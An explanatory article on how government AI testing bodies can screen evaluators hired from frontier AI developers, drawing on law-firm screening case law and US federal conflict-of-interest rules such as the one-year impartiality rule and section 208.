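# Ethical Walls and Case-Assignment Screens for Regulators Hired from Frontier AI Developers

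## What a screen is and why the number of developers matters

A screen, also called an ethical wall, is a set of procedures that keeps a named person in an organisation from working on, hearing about or influencing specified matters. Law firms use screens when a lawyer joins from a firm on the other side of a case. Regulators use them for staff hired from companies they oversee. Government offices that test advanced AI now face the same problem, because they recruit some staff from the companies whose models they test.

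Suppose an evaluator leaves a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to join a public testing body. An evaluator tests what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. In her first week, her old employer submits its next model for testing before release. She is probably the best-qualified person at the testing body to examine it, since she may well know which safeguards the company finished in a hurry. But she had lunch with the people who built it two weeks ago, and she may still own shares in the company.

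When an evaluator is screened from a case, a gatekeeper, the staff member who checks incoming work, sends the file to another evaluator. If that evaluator normally reports to her, somebody else supervises him for this job. She cannot open the results folder, she stays out of the meetings, and her colleagues know not to ask her about the model, even in casual conversation. The screen has to cover more than the final verdict. In *Recusal Obligation and Screening Arrangements*, a memorandum he wrote as director of the US Office of Government Ethics, Potts (1999) warned that preliminary discussions, interim evaluations and the supervision of subordinates may all amount to taking part. On that reading, suggesting to a colleague which attack to try first could well breach the screen.

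Recusal is an employee's duty not to take part in a matter, and a screen is the office procedure that helps her keep it. The duty remains hers even when an assistant sorts her incoming work, so she has to send back anything on that matter that the assistant lets through. Recusal without a screen is fragile because she has to recognize from an email's subject line that she shouldn't read the rest.

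Selling her shares would remove her financial stake in the company but change nothing else. US federal rules nevertheless deal mostly with an official's existing assets and relationships, and only some limited provisions cover previous employment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*.

Most screens against a former employer have an end date. The screening period, which European supervisors sometimes call "cooling-in", is the time after hiring when the official may not work on matters involving that employer. In the US it is generally one year, though the Department of Justice says it still considers appearances after that when senior officials work on a former employer's matters. Any single figure is a compromise, because knowledge of an unreleased model may become outdated within months, while a friendship with the head of the company's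 safety team can last for decades.

### Why public bodies hire from developers

A ban on hiring from developers would avoid the whole problem, but the regulator would lose the skills those hires bring. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government directorate that tests frontier models, shows what might be lost. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including alumni of OpenAI and Google. A ban would remove only some of the staff, but their experience is hard to get elsewhere. People who have worked on training the top models already know a good deal about how it is done, and according to the same article, the institute's researchers do not receive that information.

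Senior people with that background are scarce, especially in government. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving describes leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to the AI Security Institute in April 2024. He thought that all of AI safety was short of people, and that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, particularly among senior researchers. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice for him. The institute's *Careers* page now lists him as its former chief scientist, so even a successful hire may be temporary.

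Government cannot compete for these people on pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* notice for technical roles puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that scale, almost half the money is a "technical allowance" of £70,395, added to a base salary of £74,605. The New York Times reported that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Packages of that size are at least ten times the institute's maximum of about $195,000. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government.

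People who accept a pay cut of that size presumably did not come for the salary, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. But some of them call the job a "tour of duty", which implies that they plan to leave. An evaluator who expects to return to industry in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Four risks

The risk most people think of first is that an evaluator will favour her former employer, which need not involve corruption. She may accept an explanation from an old colleague that she would have questioned from a stranger, or stop probing a safeguard an hour early because she remembers how hard the team worked on it. A screen deals with this fairly well, provided that she could show such favour only through the files she no longer sees.

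The opposite risk is hostility. Some people leave a developer because they have come to think it reckless, and the company has reason to fear an examiner with a grievance. Keeping her off its files protects the company too. An evaluator may also be biased against her former employer's rivals. If she spent five years on one approach to safety, she may sincerely believe that the competing approach is worthless and rate it poorly. An ordinary screen doesn't prevent this and may even make it worse, since an evaluator barred from her old employer's files will spend more of her time on its competitors' files.

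Screens also protect confidential information, which is the main reason lawyers use them. The North Carolina State Bar, in *The Expansion of Attorney Conflict Screening*, describes protecting what the disqualified lawyer knows as the primary purpose, and the American Bar Association's definition, as quoted by the insurer CNA, likewise requires procedures adequate to protect information. In AI testing, the secrets might be an unpublished training method or a known weakness in a safeguard. If an evaluator tells the red team (the staff who simulate attacks on a model) where her former employer's defences are weak, she improves the public body's test but probably breaks a promise. She could also use what she knows when working on other companies' files, and a screen limited to her former employer would not prevent that.

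Developers and the testing body both have a practical reason to care about secrecy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has no legal power to compel access to models and depends on the companies' goodwill. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the interruption lasted 17 days. Nobody blamed a staffing conflict for the interruption, but it shows how quickly access can stop. A developer that suspected a rival's former employee of reading its files would have its own reason to stop sharing.

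Public doubt is a different kind of problem because it can do damage even when the evaluator behaves perfectly. The US federal rule on impartiality, *Personal and business relationships*, has employees consider whether the circumstances would cause "a reasonable person" to question their impartiality. The test is how the arrangement looks to an outsider who cannot check what the evaluator did. A confidential screen may keep her honest without convincing that outsider. Publishing the screen's terms would help, but a reader who learns that an agency has screened half of its senior evaluators from work involving one company or another may become more worried.

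One screen rarely addresses all four risks. Keeping a new hire off her old employer's files for a year mainly reduces the risk that she will favour that employer or be hostile to it. Protecting secrets may require limits on what she tells colleagues about any company, and countering bias against rivals may require a second evaluator to check her work on them.

### Three kinds of file

How much a screen can do also depends on the kind of work. A single-company file is regulatory work about one developer, such as a test of one model or an investigation of one incident. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. The New York Times reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days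 after the announcement. On such a file, a screen for a former Anthropic employee means that someone else does the test, but that person is harder to find when results are due within days.

A multi-company file compares or affects several named developers. One example is the institute's test of Anthropic and OpenAI models on the same simulated attack, a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Assigning the former Anthropic employee only the OpenAI half would not remove the conflict of interest, because lowering one company's score improves the other's standing, and whoever decides what counts as completing a step decides it for both.

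Sometimes the former employer's model is only the baseline for a comparison. The AI Security Institute also measured how far two openly downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lag behind closed frontier models in cyber skills, and found a gap of 4 to 7 months. An evaluator who used to work for a company that made one of those closed models has a tie to the result, even though the main finding is about the Chinese models.

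The remaining kind of work is the general rule, a standard or regulation that applies to a class of companies without naming any. An example would be a requirement that every frontier developer monitor its models for unexpected access to outside computer systems. Conflict rules usually treat such work leniently. The Office of Government Ethics (2017) gives the example of a new official at the US Department of the Interior who received an extraordinary payment from her former employer, a coal mine operator. For two years she may not help decide whether that operator must restore a particular mining site, but she may help draft legislation on restoration for all coal mines, because the legislation involves no parties.

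US law makes this distinction with the phrase "particular matter involving specific parties". The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines this as a matter, such as an investigation, application or contract, that typically involves a proceeding affecting the parties' legal rights or a transaction between identified parties. It contrasts this with a matter focused on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons" without specific parties. The Office of Government Ethics' *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), a training handout, describes a matter with specific parties as involving a very limited group of identified parties. An investigation of one developer clearly qualifies. A published ranking of five models is a less certain case because it identifies the companies but doesn't settle anyone's legal rights.

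A file can also change from general work to work involving particular developers. An evaluator might spend the spring designing a test of cyber skills for models in general, which looks like work on a general rule. In the autumn, the office runs that test on her former employer's model and three others. Her choice of tasks may have shaped all the results, even though she handled none of them. An agency that classifies files only when they open will miss this change.

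### How many developers there are

Five is a fair working figure for the number of frontier developers that a Western testing body deals with most. In December 2026 the Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that White House officials had met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. All but Nvidia, whose main business is the chips on which the others train, develop frontier models. SpaceX counts because it owns xAI, the developer of Grok. A stricter count would include only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI chiefs met the British prime minister in 2023 at the meeting from which the institute grew. A looser one would add the Chinese developers that follow some months behind.

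If the work is evenly spread among five developers, a screen against one of them removes an evaluator from about a fifth of the single-company files. Comparisons exclude her more often. If a file compares three of the five developers, chosen without regard to where staff used to work, the chance that it includes her former employer is three in five. With a hundred companies, the chance would be three in a hundred. She is excluded from every file that covers all the leading models, which is the kind ministers and journalists tend to want.

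A general rule can also favor one company more easily when it covers only a few. Legislation for all coal mines affects many operators, and one former employee would struggle to shape it to benefit one of them. The companies that signed the White House accord committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. An official could draft such a standard without naming any company and still know which of five developers already complied and which would have to rebuild its systems.

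Potts described a similar problem with stock ownership. If a company in which an official owns stock does more and more business with the government, he observed, recusal may eventually keep the official away from matters critical to the job, and the agency may then need another remedy. An evaluator hired from one of five frontier developers can face this problem on her first day if her job is to compare models. If she was hired to test one model at a time, she can do most of her work while screened from matters involving her former employer.

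## Law firms: when courts accept a screen

Law firms have used screens since at least the 1970s. Judges have had to decide which ones to trust because a firm's opponent can ask a court to remove the firm from a case. The usual dispute begins when a lawyer joins the opposing side's law firm in the middle of a lawsuit. She cannot argue against her old client, and under the rule of imputation, her conflict also disqualifies every other lawyer in the new firm unless the rules or the court accept a screen.

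Lawyers in the same firm share files, profits and gossip, so courts presume that what one of them knows, the others know too. This presumption, called imputation, is sensible but expensive. A firm that hires one associate may have to give up a client it has represented for years, and the client must then pay another firm to learn the case.

In 1974 the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted a rule that extended any lawyer's disqualification to the whole firm. The rule was hardest on people leaving government, because a senior official who had supervised many cases took all of those conflicts to the next job. According to a 1978 decision by the federal trial judge Werker, the ABA's ethics committee softened the rule in 1975, in Formal Opinion 342, because it worried that the government would struggle to recruit lawyers if private firms could not safely hire them afterwards. The committee concluded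 that the rest of a firm could continue with a case if the agency concerned was satisfied with the screen around its former official.

### What the Model Rules require

The ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them. Rule 1.0(k), which CNA quotes, defines screening as more than keeping secrets. The firm must isolate the lawyer "from any participation in a matter through the timely imposition of procedures", so a lawyer's private decision to say nothing would not be enough.

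Further requirements depend on where the lawyer comes from. Downey Law Group's *Ethics Screens* (2011) counts up to six elements in the Model Rules, three of which are part of the definition of a screen and apply in every case. Rule 1.11 adds requirements for a lawyer who leaves government for a private firm. Under North Carolina's version, set out in the State Bar's *Special Conflicts of Interest for Former and Current Government Officers and Employees*, she may not represent a client in a matter on which she worked "personally and substantially" as an official unless the agency consents in writing. Her new colleagues may take the case without that consent if the firm screens her in time, gives her no part of the fee and promptly notifies the agency in writing.

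The American Bar Association was slower to accept screens for lawyers who move between private firms. Several states allowed them first, and *Private Screening* describes how Colorado's Supreme Court followed those states after considering the question in 2006 and 2007. The association changed its own model rule in 2009. Its *Rule 1.10* (2023) now allows a screen for such a lawyer, who again gets no share of the fee, but the firm must send the former client a more detailed notice that describes the screening procedures, states that a court may be able to review them, and promises prompt answers to written objections. If the former client asks, the screened lawyer and a partner must both certify at reasonable intervals that they are complying.

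Some states still don't accept this. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* leaves the exception out, while Maine Rules of Professional Conduct's *Rule 1.10* follows the 2009 template. Vermont Rules of Professional Conduct's *Rule 1.10* permits a screen only if the lawyer took no personal or substantial part in the matter at her old firm, so a firm that hires the lawyer who ran the case cannot rely on a screen.

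### Lawyers who enter government

The Model Rules treat lawyers who move from industry into a regulator quite differently from those who move the other way. Rule 1.11(d), as reproduced in Criminal Defense Wiki's *American Bar Association Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2010), bars a government lawyer from taking part in a matter on which she worked personally and substantially in private practice or other outside employment, unless the agency gives informed consent in writing. She also remains subject to the ordinary rules on former clients, so her agency cannot release her on its own from her duty to keep an old client's secrets.

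Her conflict does not spread to her colleagues, however. The association explains in its comment on the rule that imputing conflicts to colleagues would cause special problems in a government agency, though it adds that screening the newcomer will usually be prudent. A law firm with a conflict can send the client to a competitor, but a public prosecutor has no competitor to take over a case. If one employee's conflict applied to everyone, a testing body that employed one former staff member from each of the five frontier developers could not test any of their models.

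Under the Model Rules, the rest of the testing body could work on a new hire's former employer. That employer would have fewer formal protections than a law firm's former client, because paragraph (d) requires no notice or certificates. Ratnaswamy, in *Special Conflicts of Interest for Former and Current Government Officers and Employees*, notes that the rule is not limited to people who serve as government attorneys, so a lawyer who takes a policy job at a testing body could fall under it. The rule does not cover a machine-learning engineer, so an agency that wants her to follow similar terms has to put them in its own policy or in her contract.

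### Screens that judges accepted

Because of this difference, a court is unlikely to disqualify a testing body over one recruit. Law-firm disputes are still the best evidence of what persuades a sceptical outsider that a screen works, because in each one an opponent wanted the screen to fail.

In *Kesselhaut v. United States* (1977), a New Jersey law firm sued the government over its fee for winning the Federal Housing Administration about $2.4 million in tax reductions. It hired a Washington firm where the agency's former general counsel, Mr Prothro, now worked. Prothro had supervised the lawyers who dealt with the New Jersey firm but had only occasional contact with it himself. He said at the first meeting that he could not take part. His new firm then showed him some of the documents to check what he remembered, found that he remembered very little, and took the case.

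The government objected, and a trial judge removed the firm. The full Court of Claims reinstated it. By then the firm had told its lawyers not to discuss the case with Prothro and had locked the files in a cabinet, with two partners controlling the keys. He drew a salary and had no share in the firm's earnings. The court thought automatic disqualification was too harsh where nobody had behaved unethically. But it wanted any screen to be "specific and inflexible", and warned that in some cases no screen would be enough.

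The firm in *Kesselhaut* did not write its memorandum about the locked cabinet until November 1976, more than two years after the suit began and after the lawyers had argued the case before the full court. Prothro had kept out of the case from the start, but for most of that time the firm relied on his restraint and had no written procedure. Later accounts tend to miss this weakness. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, discussed the case six years later and gave the impression that the screen had been there from the start. The episode in which colleagues showed Prothro documents would also breach most modern screens.

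*Armstrong v. McAlpin* involved a much more careful firm. Theodore Altman had been an assistant director of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where he supervised its investigation of an investment fund. He joined a New York firm in October 1975. Five months later, the receiver whom a court had put in charge of the fund's missing assets asked the firm to recover them. Before the firm sued anyone, the receiver disclosed Altman's conflict to the court, and a partner at the firm wrote to the SEC, which replied that it had no objection if the firm screened him.

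Altman had no access to the files and received no money from the case. Nobody at the firm could discuss the case in his presence or show him a document about it. He and two partners swore under penalty of perjury that he had never talked about it with them. Werker gave little weight to the SEC's approval, because the SEC and the receiver both wanted the money returned. He relied more on the sworn statements, which the other side had not contradicted.

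A panel of appeal judges reversed the trial judge, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Armstrong v. McAlpin*. All the active judges of the Second Circuit then reheard the dispute and let the firm stay on the case (*Armstrong v. McAlpin*, 1980). The Department of Justice, the SEC and three other federal agencies had filed briefs, so the government evidently considered the question important. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment in 1981 on other grounds, but later courts kept citing the Second Circuit's reasoning about screens.

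The judges in *Armstrong* accepted the screen partly because a strict rule might have made it harder for the government to hire good lawyers. A testing body that depends on recruits from developers could make the same argument about a strict rule for people joining it, rather than leaving it. An ordinary law firm has no such public reason for wanting a particular recruit.

### A late screen and a small office

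In the Seventh Circuit's *LaSalle National Bank v. County of Lake* (1983), the problem was that a law firm took almost seven months to screen a new lawyer. Marc Seidler had supervised all civil cases for Lake County, Illinois, in an office with six attorneys. He joined the Chicago firm on February 2, 1981. In June the firm sued the county for refusing a landowner access to its sewers. The firm set up a screen only in August, after the county had asked the court to disqualify it.

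Seidler swore that he had told his colleagues nothing, and nobody proved otherwise, but the judges still ruled against him and his firm. Between February and August, the firm had no procedure to prevent him from accidentally disclosing information, and the judges pointed out that only the firm could know what had happened in those months. They acknowledged in a footnote that a firm may find it hard, or even impossible, to spot every future conflict when it hires someone, but they still required a timely screen.

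The decision also shows how much a new hire may be presumed to know. Seidler had not worked on the dispute over this piece of land, but he had taken part in discussions of similar sewage agreements with other towns. The court inferred from his senior position in such a small office that he had learned the county's legal strategy. By the same reasoning, an engineer who helped run a six-person safeguards team would presumably know the weaknesses of other models besides the one she last worked on, so a screen that named only that model would be too narrow.

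The county did not have to reveal which secrets Seidler held because, as the Second Circuit explained in *Cheng v. GAF Corporation* (1980), a former client who had to prove this would need to disclose the information he wanted to protect. A frontier developer has the same problem. It can hardly send a testing body a list of its unpublished training methods and ask that its former employee never mention them, but it can describe her job and the projects she had access to, and the agency can use that description to decide what to screen her from.

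The decision in *Cheng* depended on the size of the lawyer's new firm. James Cheng was suing his employer for discrimination, with help from a legal aid office that had between four and six attorneys. One of them, Philip Gassel, had met Cheng and discussed the strategy of the case. In October 1979 Gassel joined the firm that was defending the employer. The firm had 35 lawyers, about 60 percent of them (roughly 21) in the New York office where he worked. It put him in its health law department, left the case with the labour department, and promised that he would have no part in the defence.

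The appeal judges did not question Gassel's honesty, but they feared he might accidentally give something away through daily contact with the defence lawyers while the case was still going on. They reasoned that if they still had doubts after reading about all the precautions, neither Cheng nor the public could be expected to trust the screen. They ordered the firm off the case. They distinguished *Armstrong* on several grounds, including that the SEC had agreed to the screen there, while Cheng and his lawyers had objected from the beginning.

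*Cheng* is weaker authority than its frequent citation suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court's *GAF Corp. v. Cheng* (1981) vacated the judgment because the appeals court lacked the power to hear the appeal at that stage. Cheng kept trying, and on his third attempt the trial judge removed the firm. The Second Circuit's *James K.J. Cheng v. Gaf Corporation* (1984) upheld that order, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *GAF Corp. v. Cheng* (1985) vacated the new judgment too. Neither Supreme Court order dealt with whether a screen can work in a small firm, so lawyers can still raise the worry as an argument, but it is not binding law.

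Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Court Disqualifies Firm, Despite Screening of Conflicted Lawyer, Because of Firm's Size* (2010) describes a federal case in New York in which an associate sat on the school board that his firm was suing. The firm had screened him, but the court held that the firm was too small for the screen to help.

A larger firm did better in the Sixth Circuit's *Manning v. Waring, Cox, James, Sklar and Allen* (1988). The firm, Tennessee's largest, had fifty lawyers in six departments and had hired a lawyer who previously represented its client's opponent. The trial judge ruled that no screen could work in those circumstances. The appeals court disagreed, but it did not decide whether this particular screen was adequate. It sent the case back for "objective and verifiable evidence" about the screen, with the burden of proof on the firm. The court also observed that motions to disqualify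 had become a popular tactic because they can deprive an opponent of capable lawyers.

New York's highest court has been less willing to look at the details. In *Kassis*, a 1999 case, a lawyer named Arnold had moved to the opposing firm in the middle of a lawsuit. According to New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Chinese Wall Fends Off Disqualification in First Department*, the firm promised before he started to keep all fifteen folders of the file in one partner's room, place Arnold's office a good distance away and tell him not to discuss the case with anyone. A lower appeals court accepted the arrangement. The same publication's *Can Screens Cure Conflicts in New York?* reports that the highest court called it "inconsequential" because the firm had not shown that Arnold lacked the other side's secrets. On this view, a screen doesn't help when the new lawyer has important secrets, though the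 court added that a firm must set one up even when the lawyer has none.

### What a regulator can copy

Timing should be the easiest requirement for a public body to meet. A law firm may discover a conflict months after hiring someone, when a client brings in a new lawsuit. A testing body learns from the job application which developer its recruit comes from and can be fairly sure that developer will soon submit a model, so it can restrict her access to files before her first day. If it waits until the model arrives, it repeats the mistake in *LaSalle* of screening too late.

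Separating the files is also simple. A firm can keep them in a restricted folder that logs everyone who opens it, which is better evidence than a locked cabinet. The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2023) suggests that courts may also consider whether the firm has told its staff the terms of the screen, monitors it and punishes violations. In 2001 the California Bar Journal recommended a monthly e-mail reminder that everyone has to sign off on, and a senior partner to oversee the screen. A government office could adopt all of these measures cheaply.

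The rule about fees needs some adapting for regulators. Courts do not want the screened lawyer to profit from the case, and a civil servant on a fixed salary doesn't, just as Prothro didn't. But a new hire who still owns shares in her old company keeps that financial interest even when she is screened. Sworn statements carry over more directly. The agency can ask the new hire to sign a declaration that she has stayed out of a test, and ask the people who ran the test to sign one too.

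A testing body's case for a screen is weakest on office size. Britain's AI Security Institute has about twice as many staff as the firm in *Manning* had lawyers, but the specialists in any one kind of test must be far fewer. Gassel's firm could at least put him in a different department, but an expert in cyber attacks hired to test cyber skills will sit with the other cyber testers, the people the screen is supposed to separate her from. She may also be the person they normally ask for help.

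The number of screened people also matters. The California Bar Journal noted that it is easier to screen one lawyer than a dozen. On a team of ten that includes former employees of three developers, everyone has to remember three lists of forbidden subjects, and a conversation that is harmless in front of one colleague may breach another's screen.

### The problem of checking

The main objection to screens is that nobody outside the office can verify them. The former client sees a promise and perhaps a sworn statement, both written by people who want to keep the case. The *New York Legal Ethics Reporter* describes a 1995 New York court decision that raised this problem, reasoning that judges would have to hold periodic hearings and more or less police a wall themselves to be sure it was working.

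Defenders of screens reply that a lawyer who breaches one risks serious consequences, even if the breach is hard to detect. A lawyer who lies about a screen risks professional discipline and possibly her licence, and false sworn statements can lead to prosecution. Once notified, the former client knows whom to watch and what to ask about. Washington State's rule goes further than most. The Washington LLLT Rules of Professional Conduct's *LLLT RPC 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, adapted for licensed legal technicians from the state's rule for lawyers, entitles the former client to updated affidavits showing actual compliance. Either side can also ask a court to review or supervise the screen.

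The threat of losing a licence is a good answer to the fear of deliberate leaks. It does less about accidental ones, which worried the judges in *Cheng*, because a tired person may still mention the wrong thing at lunch without noticing. Only distance from the people on the case reduces that risk much, and a small office lacks that distance.

A regulator has less of this support than a law firm does. AI evaluators have no licence to lose and no professional body to discipline them. The agency can dismiss an evaluator who breaks a screen, and in the United States the federal one-year rule on former employers may apply to her, but the agency has to notice the breach itself. The agency also risks less if a screen fails. A law firm may lose a paying client, but a court is unlikely to take a model test away from the only public body that can do it.

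An agency is free to notify the former employer, describe the screen and give an address for complaints. That would be worth doing to protect the company's secrets and the agency's continued access to its models. But notice works in law because a breach would hurt the former client, who therefore has good reason to complain. If an evaluator quietly goes easy on her old company, the company benefits. Its competitors and the public have reason to object, but the Model Rules don't require notice to either. An agency that wants someone to watch for favouritism would also have to tell competitors or the public about the screen.

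## US federal officials: the one-year rule on former employers

US federal ethics rules cover machine-learning engineers as well as lawyers, so a federal testing body does not need to write its own for a recruit from a frontier developer. A criminal law bars her from work that could affect her own finances. An impartiality rule generally keeps her off matters involving her former employer for a year, and a separate rule extends this to two years if the company gave her a special payment when she left for government. Several presidents also required their political appointees to sign a pledge with a two-year recusal.

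### Shares and money still owed

Section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, the criminal law, bars an employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter when she knows that it will have a direct and predictable effect on her financial interests, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The interests of her spouse and minor children count as her own, as do those of any organization where she is still an employee or director and any company with which she is negotiating for a job. An evaluator who begins discussing her next job with a developer must therefore stop working on its files.

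The amount of money at stake does not matter. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's decision and the value of the holding, and predictable if the chance of an effect is real rather than speculative. The regulation gives the example of an official at the National Library of Medicine who is asked to join a panel judging bids for a computer search system. She and her spouse own most of DEF Computer Corporation. She cannot serve if DEF has bid, but she can if DEF has not bid and its competitor LMN has, because a win or loss for LMN would affect DEF only indirectly, if at all.

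By the same reasoning, an evaluator who owns shares in one developer could test a rival's model. But the example fits a crowded market for computer systems better than frontier AI. If five developers compete for the same large customers, a public finding that one has an unsafe model could plausibly send business to the other four. An ethics official could therefore argue for keeping the evaluator off the rival's file as well.

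Selling the shares ends the ban. If she keeps them, she needs a waiver from the official responsible for her appointment. Before she works on the matter, that official must find in writing that her interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. The agency can also order her to sell if recusal would keep her from work that is central to her job, or if nobody else can readily do that work. In the regulation's example, the Air Force is considering promoting an employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine manufacturer to a post developing a new fighter, and it may require the employee to sell the stock as a condition of the promotion. An agency would have much the same reason to require someone it hired to compare AI models to sell.

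An employee whose agency orders her to sell shares normally has no more than 90 days to do so, and section 208 bars her from working on the affected files until she has sold them. Ninety days is ample for shares on a stock exchange, but shares in a private company can be much harder to sell because the company may control who can buy them and when. The agency has to take that into account when it sets the deadline.

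A former employer may also owe her money. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) covers unpaid bonuses. If the size of the bonus depends on overall profits, section 208 bars her from any matter that would affect the company's finances. If the amount is fixed, it normally bars her only from matters that could affect the company's ability or willingness to pay. Once she has been paid and has no other stake in the company, section 208 no longer applies. Unvested shares are a harder case, which a 2026 opinion addressed for officials on leave from AI companies.

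### Small holdings and unlisted companies

The Office of Government Ethics exempts some holdings that it considers too small or remote to matter. Under the main exemption for securities, described in the Code of Federal Regulations, an official may work on a matter affecting a company if she owns no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded stock. The office's *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000.

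Shares in an unlisted company do not qualify at any value. Even some securities that are traded fail this condition. Under Office of Government Ethics guidance, American depositary receipts, which are certificates through which investors hold foreign shares, can qualify if they are listed on the New York Stock Exchange or NASDAQ, but not if they trade over the counter. A former Google employee with $10,000 of stock in Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, could therefore use the exemption, while someone with $500 of shares in an unlisted developer could not.

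Private shares are excluded from the exemption because their value has to be estimated, though the exclusion looks harsh. If the developer later lists its shares, the exemption becomes available in principle, but by then an early employee's holding will probably be worth far more than the $15,000 limit.

An agency can also ban such holdings outright. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, forbids certain employees from owning stock in commercial banks, so an employee who buys $2,000 of bank stock cannot rely on the $15,000 limit. A testing body could adopt a similar ban on shares in frontier developers, and its ethics officials would then not need to value them.

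### A year away from the former employer

An evaluator remains subject to the impartiality rule, *Personal and business relationships*, even after she sells her shares. The rule gives her a "covered relationship" with anyone she has worked for in the past year, including as a consultant or contractor. When one of them is a party to a matter, or represents a party, she has to consider whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. If so, she stays out of the matter unless her agency clears her. The agency's designee, the official who decides these questions, can also raise the issue on his own initiative.

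The year runs from the day an official resigned from the company, so a gap between jobs shortens the screening period. Someone who leaves a developer in January and joins the government in July has about six months left, and someone who waits a full year has none, although she may know just as many people at the company. The Office of Government Ethics treats the relationship as continuing for as long as the company owes the official a bonus or severance payment, even after the year is over.

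The rule sets no time period for friendships. In one of its examples, a Defense Department employee leads the office testing a new jet engine, and his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The friendship isn't a covered relationship, but the employee could justifiably decide that a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality. His manager cannot dismiss such doubts by citing his reputation for honesty, which the rule makes irrelevant.

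### Which files the rules cover

To decide whether a federal employee may take an assignment, an ethics official first checks whether the work is a "particular matter", meaning that it focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. The eCFR gives a change to the tax rules on depreciation as an example of work that is too broad to qualify. Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways do qualify, even though they name no company. Section 208 covers every particular matter, so an employee who owned shares in a trucking company could not work on the truck standards if the standards would directly and predictably affect that company.

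The one-year rule is narrower because it applies only to a particular matter involving specific parties, and only when the former employer is one of those parties or represents one. Someone who left a trucking company last week and owns no shares in it could therefore help write the truck standards, just as the Interior Department official could help draft legislation for all coal mines.

A testing standard for frontier models would be treated like the truck standards. A class of perhaps five companies is easily discrete enough for section 208, but the standard would have no parties, so the one-year rule would not apply. The agency could still keep a former employee of one of those companies from working on the standard, because supervisors may withhold work over appearance concerns that the rules do not cover, as noted in the regulation.

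The rule is harder to apply to model tests because it is not always obvious who the parties are. If a developer gives the government access to an unreleased model under a written agreement, that agreement is a contract to which the developer is clearly a party. If the testing body downloads a public model and tests it without asking anyone, the developer's status is more doubtful. The evaluator could still use the rule's general provision for other circumstances that raise doubts about impartiality, and would be wise to do so.

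A company may also be involved in a file without being its main subject. In one of the rule's examples, an engineer has just left his job as vice president of an electronics company to join the Federal Aviation Administration. He would be right to stay away from a contract on which his old company is only a first-tier subcontractor. An AI agency could face a similar question when it tests one company's product that runs on another company's model. A former employee of the model's developer has a tie to that file even if the title doesn't name the developer.

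### Leaving payments and presidential pledges

An official who received a covered payment from her former employer must stay off specific-party matters involving that company for two years. According to the eCFR, a covered payment is anything worth more than $10,000, including an investment interest, that the company decided to give her after learning that she was being considered for a government job or had accepted one. Payments under a programme that treats other departing staff equally well are excluded. The government called covered payments "extraordinary payments" until it revised its ethics standards in 2024.

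In the regulation's example, a company's board votes to give $50,000 to a vice president who is about to become an ambassador, on top of the severance that its bylaws provide. The ordinary severance doesn't trigger a recusal, but the $50,000 triggers one lasting two years. At an AI developer, the extra payment might well be in shares. If the company lets a departing evaluator keep stock that would normally lapse, and does so because she is joining the government, she has probably received a payment covered by the rule.

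The two years run from the date of the payment. An architect who receives one a month after starting at the Army Corps of Engineers cannot work on his old firm's matters until he has been there for 25 months. A payment that arrives after he starts may also break a separate criminal law against outside additions to a federal salary. Only the head of the agency or a delegate can waive the two-year rule, and only on the ground that the payment was too small to raise reasonable doubts about the employee. The agency cannot waive it just because it badly needs the employee's skills.

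Presidential pledges went further for political appointees. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021) traces them through the Clinton, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. The Biden version, summarized in the Department of the Interior's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989*, barred appointees from specific-party matters involving a former employer for two years from the date of appointment. It covered employers from the two years before that date and also generally barred meetings with them about official business. The politically appointed head of an agency would have had to sign the pledge, but a civil servant testing models there would not.

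No such pledge appears to be in force in late 2026. AP's *Trump has canceled Biden's ethics rules* reported that President Trump cancelled the Biden order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* noted that he did not replace it with a new pledge. Groups that wanted one, including Common Cause, had praised the pledge from his first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. The Office of Government Ethics has since dropped the section on pledges from its annual agency questionnaire.

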